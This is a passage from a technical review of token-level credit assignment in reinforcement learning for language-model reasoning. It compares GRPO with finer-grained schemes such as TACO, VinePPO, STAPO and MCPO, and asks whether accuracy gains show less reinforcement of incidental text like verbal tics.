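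To test this, Cheng and colleagues removed selected tokens from the loss, repeated the update, and compared the log-probability of another token, the candidate, across the two updates. If it was higher under the original update, the removed tokens had been boosting the candidate. Randomly chosen tokens boosted 50.2% of candidates, as chance would predict, while tokens that were the same word as the candidate and also low in confidence boosted 75.0%. Sets that met only one of these conditions boosted 66.4% and 43.0%. Updating only the last layer gave 74.1% for sets that met both conditions, which supports the last-layer approximation. The approximation is rougher for individual tokens, where last-layer updates and updates to all layers agreed on the direction of change about 70% of the time.

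The removal test used plain gradient descent, whereas normal training uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Cheng and colleagues avoided Adam because its first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient, which would have blurred the influence of individual tokens. The test therefore shows how gradients interact, but the size of the effect in an ordinary run is uncertain.

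One risk that theory left open is that reinforcing "Factor instead" would also reinforce "untangle". These results make that less of a concern, since the spillover should be weak if coupling acts mostly between identical words. Spillover is more likely for common words such as "So" and "Wait". When "Wait" introduces a correction that saves a solution, the update could also encourage "Wait" where nothing needs correcting. Monte Carlo credit would not prevent this, because it would still reward the useful "Wait" and so reinforce the unnecessary ones.

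The training collapse in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* may have worked this way. The paper tested a rule that let hints reverse the sign of some tokens' credit, and training collapsed at all three thresholds tried, including the one that altered the fewest tokens. All 30 competition responses inspected from the collapsed runs ended in a loop whose repeated text began with "The", a word the rule rewarded more often than it penalized. Coupling between occurrences of "The" could have spread the error beyond the places where the rule applied, but the experiment did not test this.

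In an earlier audit, *Token Hidden Reward*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) used almost the same formula for a different purpose. They calculated how much each token in a group contributes to raising the likelihood of the group's correct responses. Most tokens contributed almost nothing, and both correct and incorrect responses contained tokens with positive and negative contributions. Training only on the tokens with large contributions gave accuracy similar to GRPO's.

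A large contribution doesn't show that a token was useful, though. The measure is high for any token that makes the observed correct responses more likely, and those responses include verbal tics. If several correct solutions open with "untangle", and the model was not certain to produce that word, reinforcing each occurrence will make the others more likely. Giving such tokens more weight, as Deng and colleagues did to improve accuracy, could therefore strengthen the tic.

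### What survives when successes and failures are mixed

From the coupling result, Cheng and colleagues derive what they call the cancellation hypothesis. For any direction $u$ in which the parameters could move, let $m_{i,u}$ measure how strongly rollout $i$ points that way. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so subtracting the group's average $\bar m_u$ changes nothing:

$$S_u = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, m_{i,u} = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\big(m_{i,u} - \bar m_u\big)$$

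The right-hand side is the group size times the covariance between the advantage and the direction. A direction therefore contributes only if it varies with success, so content equally common in successes and failures cancels.

Applied to the divisor example, with two correct and six wrong rollouts and with invented counts, the formula gives:

| Text | Correct rollouts with it | Wrong rollouts with it | Net push |
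|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's untangle this one" | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Factoring | 2 of 2 | 1 of 6 | +2.89 |
| Miscounting in pairs | 1 of 2 | 4 of 6 | −0.58 |
| A stray word, used once | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 | +1.73 |

Over the whole group, the tic receives no net credit and the miscount becomes less likely, although both received +1.73 in the successful rollout. Broadcast credit already cancels much of the reinforcement of content that successes and failures share, provided that the failures are in the same update. It still reinforces the stray word, because no failed rollout contains it.

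Other studies reach similar conclusions by different methods. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) examines rollouts that begin with identical text. The shared opening effectively receives the average reward of all the rollouts that continue from it, which is a crude form of Monte Carlo credit that requires no extra sampling. Such overlaps were very common in real training groups. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that, with very large groups, GRPO's average update points in the same direction as one based on exact token-level credit, apart from the division by the standard deviation.

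In practice, groups are small, so a neutral phrase can correlate with success by chance. The eight-rollout example with the neutral marker showed how often this happens. Failed rollouts also don't cancel the reinforcement of the redundant check at the end of the divisor solution, because they never reach the point where the problem has been solved.

Cancelling does not distinguish useful shared text from useless shared text. If all eight rollouts factor 72 correctly and six of them then make a mistake, factoring gets no more credit than the tic. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) lists this weak signal on shared tokens among GRPO's faults. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalizing certain tokens in wrong responses also made correct responses less likely, and proposes reducing the penalty on those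 tokens.

### Training on successes alone

Cheng and colleagues tested what cancellation removes in practice by running two updates from the same checkpoint on the same rollouts, one with ordinary GRPO and one with the advantage of every failed rollout set to zero. They then measured the change in every token of the full batch, including the failures, and grouped the tokens by part of speech.

With successes only, template tokens such as symbols and determiners received the largest share of the total boost. Individual formatting tokens were among those boosted. With failures included, the boost shifted towards nouns, verbs and conjunctions. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from surface patterns to reasoning.

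The grouping is a weak measure of incidental content, because a symbol such as an equals sign may be essential and a conjunction such as "so" may be filler. Pan and colleagues found that connectives are sensitive to harmless prompt edits, so a shift towards conjunctions could even be a shift towards incidental content. The caption of the published chart also lists conjunctions under two groups. The chart gives shares of the total boost, so it does not show whether any particular template token was boosted less in absolute terms.

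Auditing a single batch can also give a misleading result. Suppose a neutral phrase appears in 95% of responses and an update uses four successful rollouts, each with an advantage of +1. Each rollout that contains the phrase raises its score by 0.05, and each one without it lowers the score by 0.95. In 81% of such batches, all four rollouts contain the phrase and its score rises by 0.20. In most of the others, one rollout lacks it and the score falls by 0.80. The average change over all batches is zero, as it must be in theory for neutral text, but someone who audits one batch will usually see the score rise.

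The boost to template tokens therefore shows that training on successes is noisier, but not that prolonged training of this kind would make those tokens more common. If four failures with an advantage of −1 also contain the phrase, the update does not change the phrase's score. Cheng and colleagues extend this point to the size of the whole update. If the gradients of any two rollouts for the same prompt overlap by a constant $c$, mixing positive and negative advantages reduces the squared size of the update from $\sum_i A_i^2 \lVert g_i\rVert^2$ to $\sum_i A_i^2\,(\lVert g_i\rVert^2 - c)$. In practice, Adam may undo part of this benefit, since it enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients have been small.

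### Whether boosted tokens raise the chance of success

A smaller, less noisy update could still boost the wrong tokens. Cheng and colleagues therefore sampled equal numbers of boosted and suppressed tokens and estimated the value of each by running 256 Monte Carlo continuations from just before the token and 256 from just after it.

Continuations that start before the token will often choose the same token again, which makes its effect look smaller than it is. If the model picks a token 80% of the time, and success is 60% after that token and 50% after the alternatives, then success from before the token is 58%. The simple difference is only two points. Dividing by the chance of picking something else recovers the full ten:

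$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\hat V(s_{\text{after}}) - \hat V(s_{\text{before}})}{1 - \pi(y_t \mid s)} = \frac{0.60 - 0.58}{0.20} = 0.10$$

Boosted tokens had a higher average value than suppressed ones in both successful and failed rollouts. The gap widened as the batch grew from 16 to 96 and as the number of rollouts per prompt rose from one to eight, most clearly among the most valuable quarter of tokens. It also widened when Cheng and colleagues repeated the update on the same batch. When almost all the rollouts in a batch succeeded or almost all failed, the gap shrank and sometimes turned negative.

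This is the study's strongest evidence that broadcast credit does some credit assignment on its own, because the estimates are based on actual success rates rather than a token's appearance. The growth with sample size also fits the theory, because more rollouts bring a single update closer to the average update.

The gap is small, however. The chart that tracks it against batch and group size plots it in thousandths of a success rate. Suppose useful tokens raise success by ten points, all others are neutral, and the gap is half a point. Useful tokens could then make up 10% of the boosted group and 5% of the suppressed group, which would leave 90% of the boosted tokens neutral. A difference in averages therefore doesn't show how many incidental tokens an update strengthens, and the individual estimates are too noisy to show it. At a 50% success rate, 256 continuations at each end give a standard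 error of about 4.4 points on the simple difference, and the division makes it larger for tokens the model was confident about.

The gap also depends on entropy. Cheng and colleagues ranked tokens by entropy and selected a growing share of them, starting with the highest. The gap rose until the selection included about 40% of the tokens, then fell. Broadcast credit therefore separates good choices from bad ones less well at the most uncertain tokens than at some others, which is another reason to doubt that entropy measures how much credit a token should get.

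*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares base models with their reinforcement-trained versions and finds that often more than 80% and sometimes more than 98% of token positions had almost the same distribution before and after training. Most of the small boosts and suppressions in single updates evidently have little effect by the end of a training run. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that updates concentrate on tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and reports that swapping tokens at a small share of positions was enough to reproduce the trained model's accuracy. Neither result rules out new habits, because changing one or two positions is enough to give a response a new opening phrase. Positions that changed but weren't needed for accuracy would be a sensible place to look for such a phrase.

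### Batches that break the cancellation

If failed rollouts offset the credit that correct ones give to shared text, it should matter which rollouts enter an update together. Training software often splits a large batch into smaller ones by token count, which can send rollouts for the same prompt to different updates. In the divisor example, one update might get both correct rollouts and two wrong ones, and the next might get the other four wrong ones. The tic that all eight share would get a total advantage of +2.31 in the first update and −2.31 in the second. These do not cancel exactly, because the first update changes the model before the second is applied.

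Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies. Query-preserved batching keeps all the rollouts for a prompt in one update. Reward-balanced batching collects rollouts until the update contains enough successes and failures, then discards the surplus. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Plain GRPO | Query-preserved | Reward-balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
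| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gain came on a model whose baseline run collapsed, so part of that gain came from preventing the collapse. The gain on the 4-billion-parameter model was 1.7 points, and the table gives no spread over repeated runs. Cheng and colleagues also tested putting successes and failures into separate updates, and performance dropped substantially.

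These results agree with the cancellation hypothesis, but accuracy cannot show that the remedies reduced incidental content. Reward-balanced batching also changes which prompts and rollouts the model learns from, and it needs more generated text per update. A planted neutral marker would give a cleaner test. If the hypothesis is right, the marker's frequency should vary more between runs when the software splits a prompt's rollouts across several updates.

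Some training methods are designed without the filter that comes from cancellation within a prompt. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) trains on one rollout per prompt and acknowledges that it has no such cancellation. *TTPO* (2026) applies GRPO only to responses that disagree with the majority answer, so no successes offset the penalties on correct steps in those responses. It masks half of the tokens to limit the damage. Finer credit can help more in these settings than in ordinary GRPO with a good mix of successes and failures in each group, and a comparison made in one setting may not carry over to the other.

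### Errors that keep their positive credit

*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses text like the stray word in the divisor table. Sampling from a model's full vocabulary occasionally produces a token that makes no sense in context. If the model recovers and reaches the right answer, broadcast credit rewards that token too. Lou and colleagues call this positive-credit contamination.

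To see whether it persists, they had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in successful rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base during the first 50 GRPO updates. The marked passages contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint. The paper does not report how many tokens Claude examined. The marked passages would make up about 0.5% of the text if it read 500,000 tokens per checkpoint, or about 5% if it read 50,000.

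The count also measures errors, which are not the same as incidental content. A marked error may lower the chance of success, like the miscount in the divisor example, or have no effect on it. A verbal tic that contains no error would go unmarked. The counted tokens received positive credit, but Lou and colleagues did not measure whether they became more likely. Cheng and colleagues found that many tokens in successful rollouts become less likely.

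Lou and colleagues built a synthetic task to isolate the effect of broadcast credit. The agent makes a sequence of choices, each from 100,000 actions, and the right action is known at every step. A few actions earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing. One learner gets broadcast credit based on the total reward for the sequence, and the other gets credit for each step based on that step's own reward. Good actions start out somewhat more likely than bad ones, to imitate a pretrained model. The curves average ten random seeds.

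Step-level credit did better in every setting, and its lead grew with longer sequences, fewer good actions and smaller groups. Noise in the total reward explains this pattern. For a 100-step sequence, the total reward also reflects 99 choices unrelated to the one being credited, and a larger group averages out more of that noise.

The task leaves out several features of language that matter here. The learner has separate parameters for every step, so an update to one step cannot affect another. Each action is either right or wrong, never neutral, and a later step cannot repair an earlier one. The learner with step-level credit also receives a reward for every step, which training on final answers does not provide. The experiment shows that broadcast credit slows learning, but it does not test whether broadcast credit makes useless actions more common than they were at the start.

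### Reducing credit for improbable tokens

TACO, the method that Lou and colleagues propose, treats improbable tokens as suspected errors. It compares a token's probability $p$ with a threshold that depends on the entropy $H$ of the model's distribution at that point. Their formula simplifies to

$$\tau = \alpha e^{-H}, \qquad w = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda\,(1 - p/\tau) & \text{if } p < \tau \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

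with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.9$. The weight $w$ multiplies the advantage in successful rollouts only, and failed rollouts keep their full penalties.

An unlikely token is more suspicious when the model strongly favored another, so it loses more of its positive credit. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1%. If the model put nearly all its probability on another token, $H$ is near zero, the threshold is 1%, and the unlikely token keeps 19% of its positive credit. If the model split nearly all its probability evenly among about seven other tokens, $H$ is about 2, the threshold falls to 0.14%, and the unlikely token keeps about three-quarters.

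Since entropy is never negative, the threshold never exceeds 1%, so a token that the model picks more than 1% of the time in its context always keeps its full credit. TACO would therefore not reduce credit for the neutral marker, which appears in half the responses, or for any established verbal tic. It could slow a phrase that is just starting to spread, but often only at the first word. Once the model has written an unlikely "Daisy", the words that follow may be quite predictable and keep their full credit.

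The method changes very little of the training signal. On average, about 1.9% of the tokens in successful rollouts lost some credit, but the median was only 0.2%, so a few unusually high measurements raised the average. The mean weight rose from 0.996 to 0.9998 during training.

Accuracy nevertheless improved on all four models. These figures are percentages averaged over eight mathematics and science benchmarks and three runs.

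| Model | GRPO | TACO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.6 | 31.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.6 | 43.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1 | 46.3 | 2.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 44.0 | 46.6 | 2.6 |

These averages had standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the gains are larger than the usual variation between runs. TACO also scored higher on average than STAPO, a related method that silences rare tokens. When Lou and colleagues trained the two Qwen3 models for twice as long, GRPO's accuracy on one competition benchmark levelled off and then fell, while TACO's kept rising.

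They also ran a random-weight control on the smallest model, reducing credit for randomly chosen tokens at the same rate and by the same amount. It scored 27.0%, compared with 31.7% for TACO. Using probability without the entropy adjustment gave 29.8%, and removing all positive credit from the flagged tokens gave 29.1%. Choosing the right tokens evidently matters, but the random control probably exaggerates how much, because it scored 1.6 points below plain GRPO even though reducing credit for around 2% of tokens at random should do almost no harm. They report no spread over repeated runs for this ablation, so an unlucky run may account for part of the difference.

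A change in entropy, the randomness of the model's output, could also explain the gains. *STARE* (2026) shows that reinforcing a token raises entropy when the token is more surprising than average at that point. Every token that TACO flags is far above that level, so cutting its positive credit also removes one cause of rising entropy. Lou and colleagues did observe lower and steadier entropy under TACO. The random control cannot separate the two explanations, because most randomly chosen tokens are not surprising. A run that held entropy at the same level by other means would be more informative.

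### Whether TACO reduces the errors it targets

Lou and colleagues report the number of marked error tokens only for GRPO training, so a reader can't compare how often the errors occur under TACO. Their evidence that TACO suppresses these errors consists of example responses and training diagnostics.

One example, a geometry solution from Qwen3-4B-Base, begins with an unnecessary table, continues with broken formulas and a line of Korean containing "Daisy", then restates the problem and gives the right answer. Its advantage was 2.65, which in a group of eight means the other seven rollouts failed. TACO reduced the credit for the stray tokens and kept full credit for the solution. The example illustrates how the weights work in one training response, but it does not show what the model wrote afterwards.

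The rise in the mean weight is more suggestive, because it means the tokens TACO penalizes became rarer during training. But a model usually becomes more confident during reinforcement learning, and that alone makes it sample fewer improbable tokens. The same measurement on a GRPO run would show how much of the decline in penalized tokens TACO caused. Responses also grew longer under TACO than under the baselines. Lou and colleagues take this as a sign of more complete reasoning, but they did not measure how much of the added text was redundant.

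### How far the two accounts conflict

Lou and colleagues assume that positive credit reinforces a token, but Cheng and colleagues show that this is often false. Cheng and colleagues have the better evidence for text that many rollouts share, because they measured changes in probability and checked the result against actual success rates. An established verbal tic appears in failures as well as successes, so there should be little steady reinforcement of it for finer credit assignment to remove.

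Rare errors are different because nothing in the same batch cancels their credit. A token like "Daisy", for example, occurs in one rollout and has no counterpart in the failures. Its term is also large because it is a low-confidence token. Cancellation is therefore weakest on the tokens where TACO intervenes, so the two accounts are consistent.

Even so, one lucky reward does not necessarily make the model use a token regularly. A token with a probability of 0.1% at a given point appears there in fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses, so the model is unlikely to repeat it there soon. Clipping also limits how far one batch can raise the token's probability, to about 0.128% under the upper limit of 1.28 that Lou and colleagues used. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) confirms that clipping affects low-probability tokens more often, because their ratios vary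 more, and shows that making more updates per batch can reverse which tokens dominate the training signal. An audit of the first update may therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

Researchers could combine the two methods without any new technique. They could mark errors and redundant phrases in successful rollouts, use swap tests to confirm which of them are neutral, and record how their probabilities change under GRPO and under TACO. They would need to take these measurements on fresh rollouts over many updates, since the tokens in a single batch depend partly on chance.

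## Training comparisons scored by accuracy

Researchers who propose a finer credit scheme usually train one model with it, train another with GRPO or PPO, and compare how many test problems each solves. The better studies give good evidence that finer credit can improve training. They give much weaker evidence that it reduces reinforcement of incidental content, because a change that raises accuracy can leave the amount of incidental content the same or even increase it.

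### Monte Carlo credit against a learned critic

Monte Carlo credit for language models goes back to VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues posted in October 2024 and presented at ICML 2025. A 2015 algorithm had already estimated values by restarting from intermediate points, but few training environments allow restarts as easily as text does.

VinePPO splits each solution into steps at line breaks or punctuation and samples nine continuations from each boundary. The model does not train on these continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues used two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and two datasets, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems).

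The PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, and the researchers had tuned the shared settings for PPO. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and three other baselines. Its lead was larger on MATH, where PPO solved 42.8% of the problems with the 7B model. The paper plots the other scores but doesn't list them.

To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared PPO's and VinePPO's value estimates with success rates from 256 continuations, counting an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the success rate. The accuracy of PPO's value network started low and rose to 65%, while VinePPO's accuracy stayed between 70% and 90%. For most of training, the value network was also close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Yet it explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, which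 would normally suggest a well-trained network, so a network can evidently predict which solutions will succeed without identifying which steps help.

VinePPO estimates success rates from nine continuations, so its estimates can only be multiples of one-ninth. If the true success rate is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, and both count as wrong. If it is one-third, the estimate is correct about 27% of the time. VinePPO's 70% to 90% accuracy must therefore come mostly from points where the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. At those points the method can withhold credit from a redundant check, but its credit is noisy while the outcome is still uncertain. In one of the paper's examples, simplifying 2·7 to 14 inside a fraction gets −0.3 and the next line gets +0.4, both of which could be sampling noise, since neither step is a mistake or an insight.

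Kazemnejad and colleagues also varied the number of continuations on RhoMath 1.1B, and accuracy rose as the number increased from one to three to nine. They rescaled advantages to the same spread in every run, so using more continuations did not simply produce larger updates. This is good evidence that more precise credit assignment itself improves accuracy.

The same rescaling makes the effect on incidental text harder to predict. In the earlier calculation, nine continuations reduced the standard deviation of a neutral step's credit from 0.5 to 0.24 when the chance of success was 50%. If most steps in a batch have credit near zero, the standard deviation for the whole batch might be only 0.15. Dividing by it would turn 0.24 into 1.6, while GRPO's division by its group's standard deviation turns 0.5 into 1. The neutral step would then drift further per update than under GRPO. The division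 would also scale up the credit of useful steps by the same factor, so the model would learn faster too. A fair test would therefore compare drift at equal accuracy.

The paper's closest evidence about incidental content is that VinePPO was more accurate than PPO at the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial model, a measure of how far each model had moved in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues credit this to the many steps with zero advantage, which VinePPO does not update on. If those steps contained verbal habits, VinePPO would have reduced hitchhiking. But the divergence combines changes to all kinds of text, so VinePPO may instead have made fewer harmful changes to the mathematics. PPO also doesn't use broadcast credit, so the result doesn't compare finer credit with broadcast credit.

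A comparison with GRPO would be more relevant, but the penalty for drifting from the reference model was 30 times as strong in the GRPO runs as in the VinePPO runs (0.003 instead of 0.0001). That penalty also limits changes in how often a model uses particular phrases, so even counting phrases in the final models' outputs could not isolate the effect of credit assignment.

Later work has supported the accuracy gain but questioned whether it justifies the extra text generation. In the tests by Singh and colleagues described earlier, Monte Carlo credit was slightly more accurate than GRPO after equal numbers of updates but far less accurate after equal amounts of generated text. Other researchers have looked for signals that need no continuations.

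### Weighting by position or entropy

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, adapted eligibility traces, a classic technique that passes each prediction error back to earlier actions, with a weight that shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ per step. GRPO has no value network to supply a separate error at each position, so they used the rollout's advantage $A$ as the error everywhere. On the first update from a batch, the token at position $j$ of a $T$-token response then receives a total of

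$$A\sum_{t=j}^{T}\lambda^{\,t-j} \;=\; A\,\frac{1-\lambda^{\,T-j+1}}{1-\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$, one of the values tested, the first token of a long response gets about 100 times as much credit as the last. A second version multiplies each token's loss by the trace at that point, so the weight instead starts at 1 for the first token and rises towards 100 later in the response.

Parthasarathi and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and report that every version improved significantly on GRPO. The average gain across five mathematics benchmarks was more than 3 points, and 4.5 points for the 7B model.

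If a solution opens with "Let's untangle this one", the original version gives the phrase as much credit as almost anything else in the response, and the reversed version gives it almost none. Both versions raised accuracy, so we can't tell from the gain which one reinforces opening phrases less. Because the weights depend only on a token's position, the reversed version would also give almost no credit to a useful first step.

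The gain may also have a simpler cause. According to the published formulas, both versions make the reward term up to 100 times as large but leave the penalty for drifting from the reference model unchanged. The penalty is then weaker relative to the reward, which could speed up learning regardless of which tokens get the credit.

GTPO weights tokens by entropy instead. Tan, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, give each token of a successful response a fixed reward plus a bonus:

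$$\tilde r_{i,t} \;=\; \alpha_1 + \alpha_2\, \frac{H_{i,t}}{\text{mean entropy at position } t \text{ over successful responses}}$$

The two coefficients sum to about 1. In failed responses, the tokens with the lowest entropy get the largest penalties, on the reasoning that confident mistakes deserve more blame. The rule affects every token. Tan and colleagues report that it performs significantly better than DAPO, the GRPO variant used in the span-masking study.

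This formula gives the first word of an opening tic the same reward as uniform credit would. All responses to a prompt start from the same text, so they have the same entropy at the first token and the ratio is exactly 1. Later in the responses, the formula compares the 200th token of one solution with the 200th token of another, even if one token is in the setup and the other is in the final steps.

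The paper's implementation section gives a different formula, which divides by the geometric mean of the entropies within one response. Suppose 80% of the tokens have an entropy of 0.01 and the rest have an entropy of 1. The geometric mean is about 0.025, so each uncertain token gets a bonus of $40\,\alpha_2$, and a tic with many possible alternatives would gain a lot. The paper's argument that its weighting preserves the total reward holds for the first formula but not for this one. The later standardization over the batch can restore the overall scale, but not the original balance between tokens.

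### Silencing one token in ten thousand

Liu, He and colleagues (2026) change far fewer tokens in *STAPO*. They attribute unstable training to about 0.01% of tokens, which appear in correct responses, contribute little to the answer and still receive the full reward. Their method drops these tokens from the update and renormalizes the loss over the rest. They report an average improvement of 7.13% over GRPO and two other methods on six mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen models of 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In another version of the abstract, they say only that such tokens can make training unstable.

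Such a small number of tokens can matter because a token's gradient is larger when its probability is lower. The gradient with respect to a sampled token's own score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This is 0.999 for a token with a probability of 0.1% and 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that improbable tokens disproportionately influence updates and hold back learning on probable ones.

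In a batch of 128 responses with 3,000 tokens each, 0.01% is about 38 tokens. A phrase that opens half of the responses would almost never be among those 38, so it would keep its full broadcast credit, as under TACO. STAPO therefore improved accuracy while leaving the credit for nearly all incidental text unchanged.

Such a phrase might even drift faster. Training software commonly shrinks the whole update when its gradient exceeds a set size, so a few extreme tokens can reduce the effect of every other token in the batch. Without the extreme tokens, the others have more influence, including the neutral ones.

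### Rewarding close calls

One of the largest recent gains comes from MCPO, the method introduced in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). MCPO weights each token based on how close the model came to choosing a different one. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities at a position, the margin is $M = p_1 - p_2$. A margin of 0.9 or more gives a score $h$ of 0, a margin of 0.3 or less gives 1, and the score changes linearly in between. The raw weight is $4^{h}$ in responses with a positive advantage and $4^{-h}$ in those with a negative one. MCPO then rescales the weights to average 1 over the response.

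Close calls therefore get more of the credit for success and less of the blame for failure. The researchers trained two models on 2,048 mathematics problems per run and tested them on 297 competition problems, with 32 answers to each. They averaged accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Measure | MiniCPM5-2B, GRPO | MiniCPM5-2B, MCPO | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Qwen3-4B, MCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 29.4% | 35.95% | 23.0% | 27.8% |
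| Solved at least once in 32 tries | 58.1% | 71.9% | 49.3% | 58.6% |
| Mean answer length in tokens | 1,208 | 3,275 | 1,621 | 3,697 |

MCPO had higher accuracy in all five pairs of MiniCPM runs and all three pairs of Qwen runs. The MiniCPM gain was 6.55 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 9.0. The Qwen gain was 4.75 points, with a p-value of 0.083, so Liu and colleagues treat it as consistent with the MiniCPM result but not established. Most of the gain came on problems that GRPO solved some of the time. Accuracy hardly changed on problems that GRPO solved in more than three-quarters of attempts.

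The answers also became two to three times longer. Across the ten MiniCPM runs, accuracy and average answer length had a correlation of 0.87. MCPO's two largest gains came against GRPO runs with very short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens. Excluding those two comparisons, the average gain is still 5.2 points, so they do not explain the whole difference. But without a length-matched GRPO run, the experiment cannot show whether better credit led to longer reasoning or whether longer reasoning was enough to raise the score.

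Neither explanation implies less incidental text. If a verbal tic appeared equally often per thousand tokens under both methods, a MiniCPM answer would contain 2.7 times as many tics after MCPO. The extra 2,000 tokens could be useful derivations, repeated checks or filler, and we can't tell these apart from accuracy.

MCPO's formula also suggests that a neutral marker would drift more. Suppose one token in five is a close call with a score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0. After rescaling, a close call has a weight of 2.5 in a successful response and 0.29 in a failed one. A marker that splits evenly between "work" and "step" is a close call every time. Its average push is still zero, because both words get the same weight, but failures no longer offset successes within a group. If half of the group succeeds, the variance of the push is

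$$\frac{2.5^2 + 0.29^2}{2} \approx 3.2$$

times that of plain GRPO, and the marker would typically drift about 1.8 times as far over the same number of updates. No one has measured this. It shows that a scheme can raise accuracy by several points while its formula predicts more hitchhiking.

### Comparisons that found no gain

Several forms of token weighting failed to improve accuracy across more than 100 runs reported in a self-published research log from early 2026, which has not been peer reviewed. One method, SEPA, moved the surprisal of routine tokens towards their average before using it to set the weights. A second method moved surprisal away from the average. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three runs each, SEPA reached 47.5% and the second method 47.7%, compared with 47.6% for plain GRPO. On a 30-billion-parameter model, SEPA was 2.6 points ahead over three runs, but a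 difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.26).

The developers then tried a gate that depends on whether the response succeeded. It kept more of the credit on surprising tokens in successful responses and less of the blame on them in failed ones. Accuracy differed from the baseline by −0.6 to +1.6 points across four models, and the two largest differences came from single runs. The gated gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.954 with the ordinary one, which is an angle of 17 degrees. In the log, this is described as a change of about 5%. A stricter version that kept only a fifth of the tokens turned the gradient by 68 degrees and lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 1.8 points.

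These results help balance papers that introduce a method and report that it outperformed others, but the setup may have been too insensitive to detect a gain. A tenfold change in the learning rate made no difference either. In one series of runs, accuracy on the training batches was 97% at update 95 and 51% at update 99, so the scores depended heavily on which problems were in each batch. Several SEPA runs also used a different response-level advantage from the baseline, which makes it harder to attribute even a null result to the token weights.

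The nearest equivalent in the published papers is that span masking did not improve results on code. None of these null results shows whether incidental phrases drifted more or less.

### One gain, several possible causes

Suppose a method has the effect of multiplying every push by $c$. Useful behaviour then reaches a given level in $1/c$ as many updates. The variance of a neutral marker's push grows by $c^2$ per update, so by the time the model reaches that level of accuracy, the total variance is

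$$c^2 \times \frac{1}{c} = c$$

times what it would have been. With $c = 2$, the model learns twice as fast, and the marker typically drifts 1.4 times as far by the time accuracy is equal. More precise credit would also speed up learning, but with less drift. The same improvement on a benchmark can therefore accompany opposite changes in incidental text.

Adam's rescaling complicates this slightly because it would largely cancel a doubling of every advantage, but not a doubling of the learning rate. It also enlarges the steps when gradients become less noisy, so better precision and larger steps may occur together.

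The step size can change even when the average weight stays at 1. *ARCA* fixes the total weight to separate the redistribution of credit from simple rescaling, and *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* also caps the largest weight. But near-certain tokens have tiny gradients whatever their weight, so moving credit from them to uncertain tokens makes the update larger even though the average advantage has not changed.

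Gains from finer credit may also come from more stable training. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) tested token weighting on agents that solve puzzles and shop on a simulated website. It reports that models trained with uniform credit often reached a good policy partway through and then lost it, while weighting prevented the late drop or helped the model recover. Comparing final checkpoints would therefore show a larger benefit from finer credit than comparing each run's best checkpoint. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) found that different training recipes took the same base model to similar performance once training was stable and long enough. That study did not compare credit schemes, but its result is a reason to doubt that every gain in a short run comes from identifying the right tokens.

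The table lists what each cause would do to a neutral phrase and which extra training run would help to identify it.

| Cause of the higher score | Expected effect on neutral text | Run that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| More precise credit | Less drift | Same method with fewer continuations |
| Larger effective steps | More drift | GRPO with a tuned learning rate |
| Fewer extreme updates | Little direct change for common phrases | Same number of random tokens silenced |
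| Higher entropy | Slower narrowing towards favourite phrases | GRPO held at the same entropy |
| Longer answers | More of it per answer | GRPO matched for length |

A method could also reduce incidental text without changing accuracy, even if it stopped all drift in redundant checks and closing remarks, where exact step credit has its clearest theoretical advantage. A researcher who selects methods by accuracy might then discard the one that reduces hitchhiking the most.

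### Which studies can separate the causes

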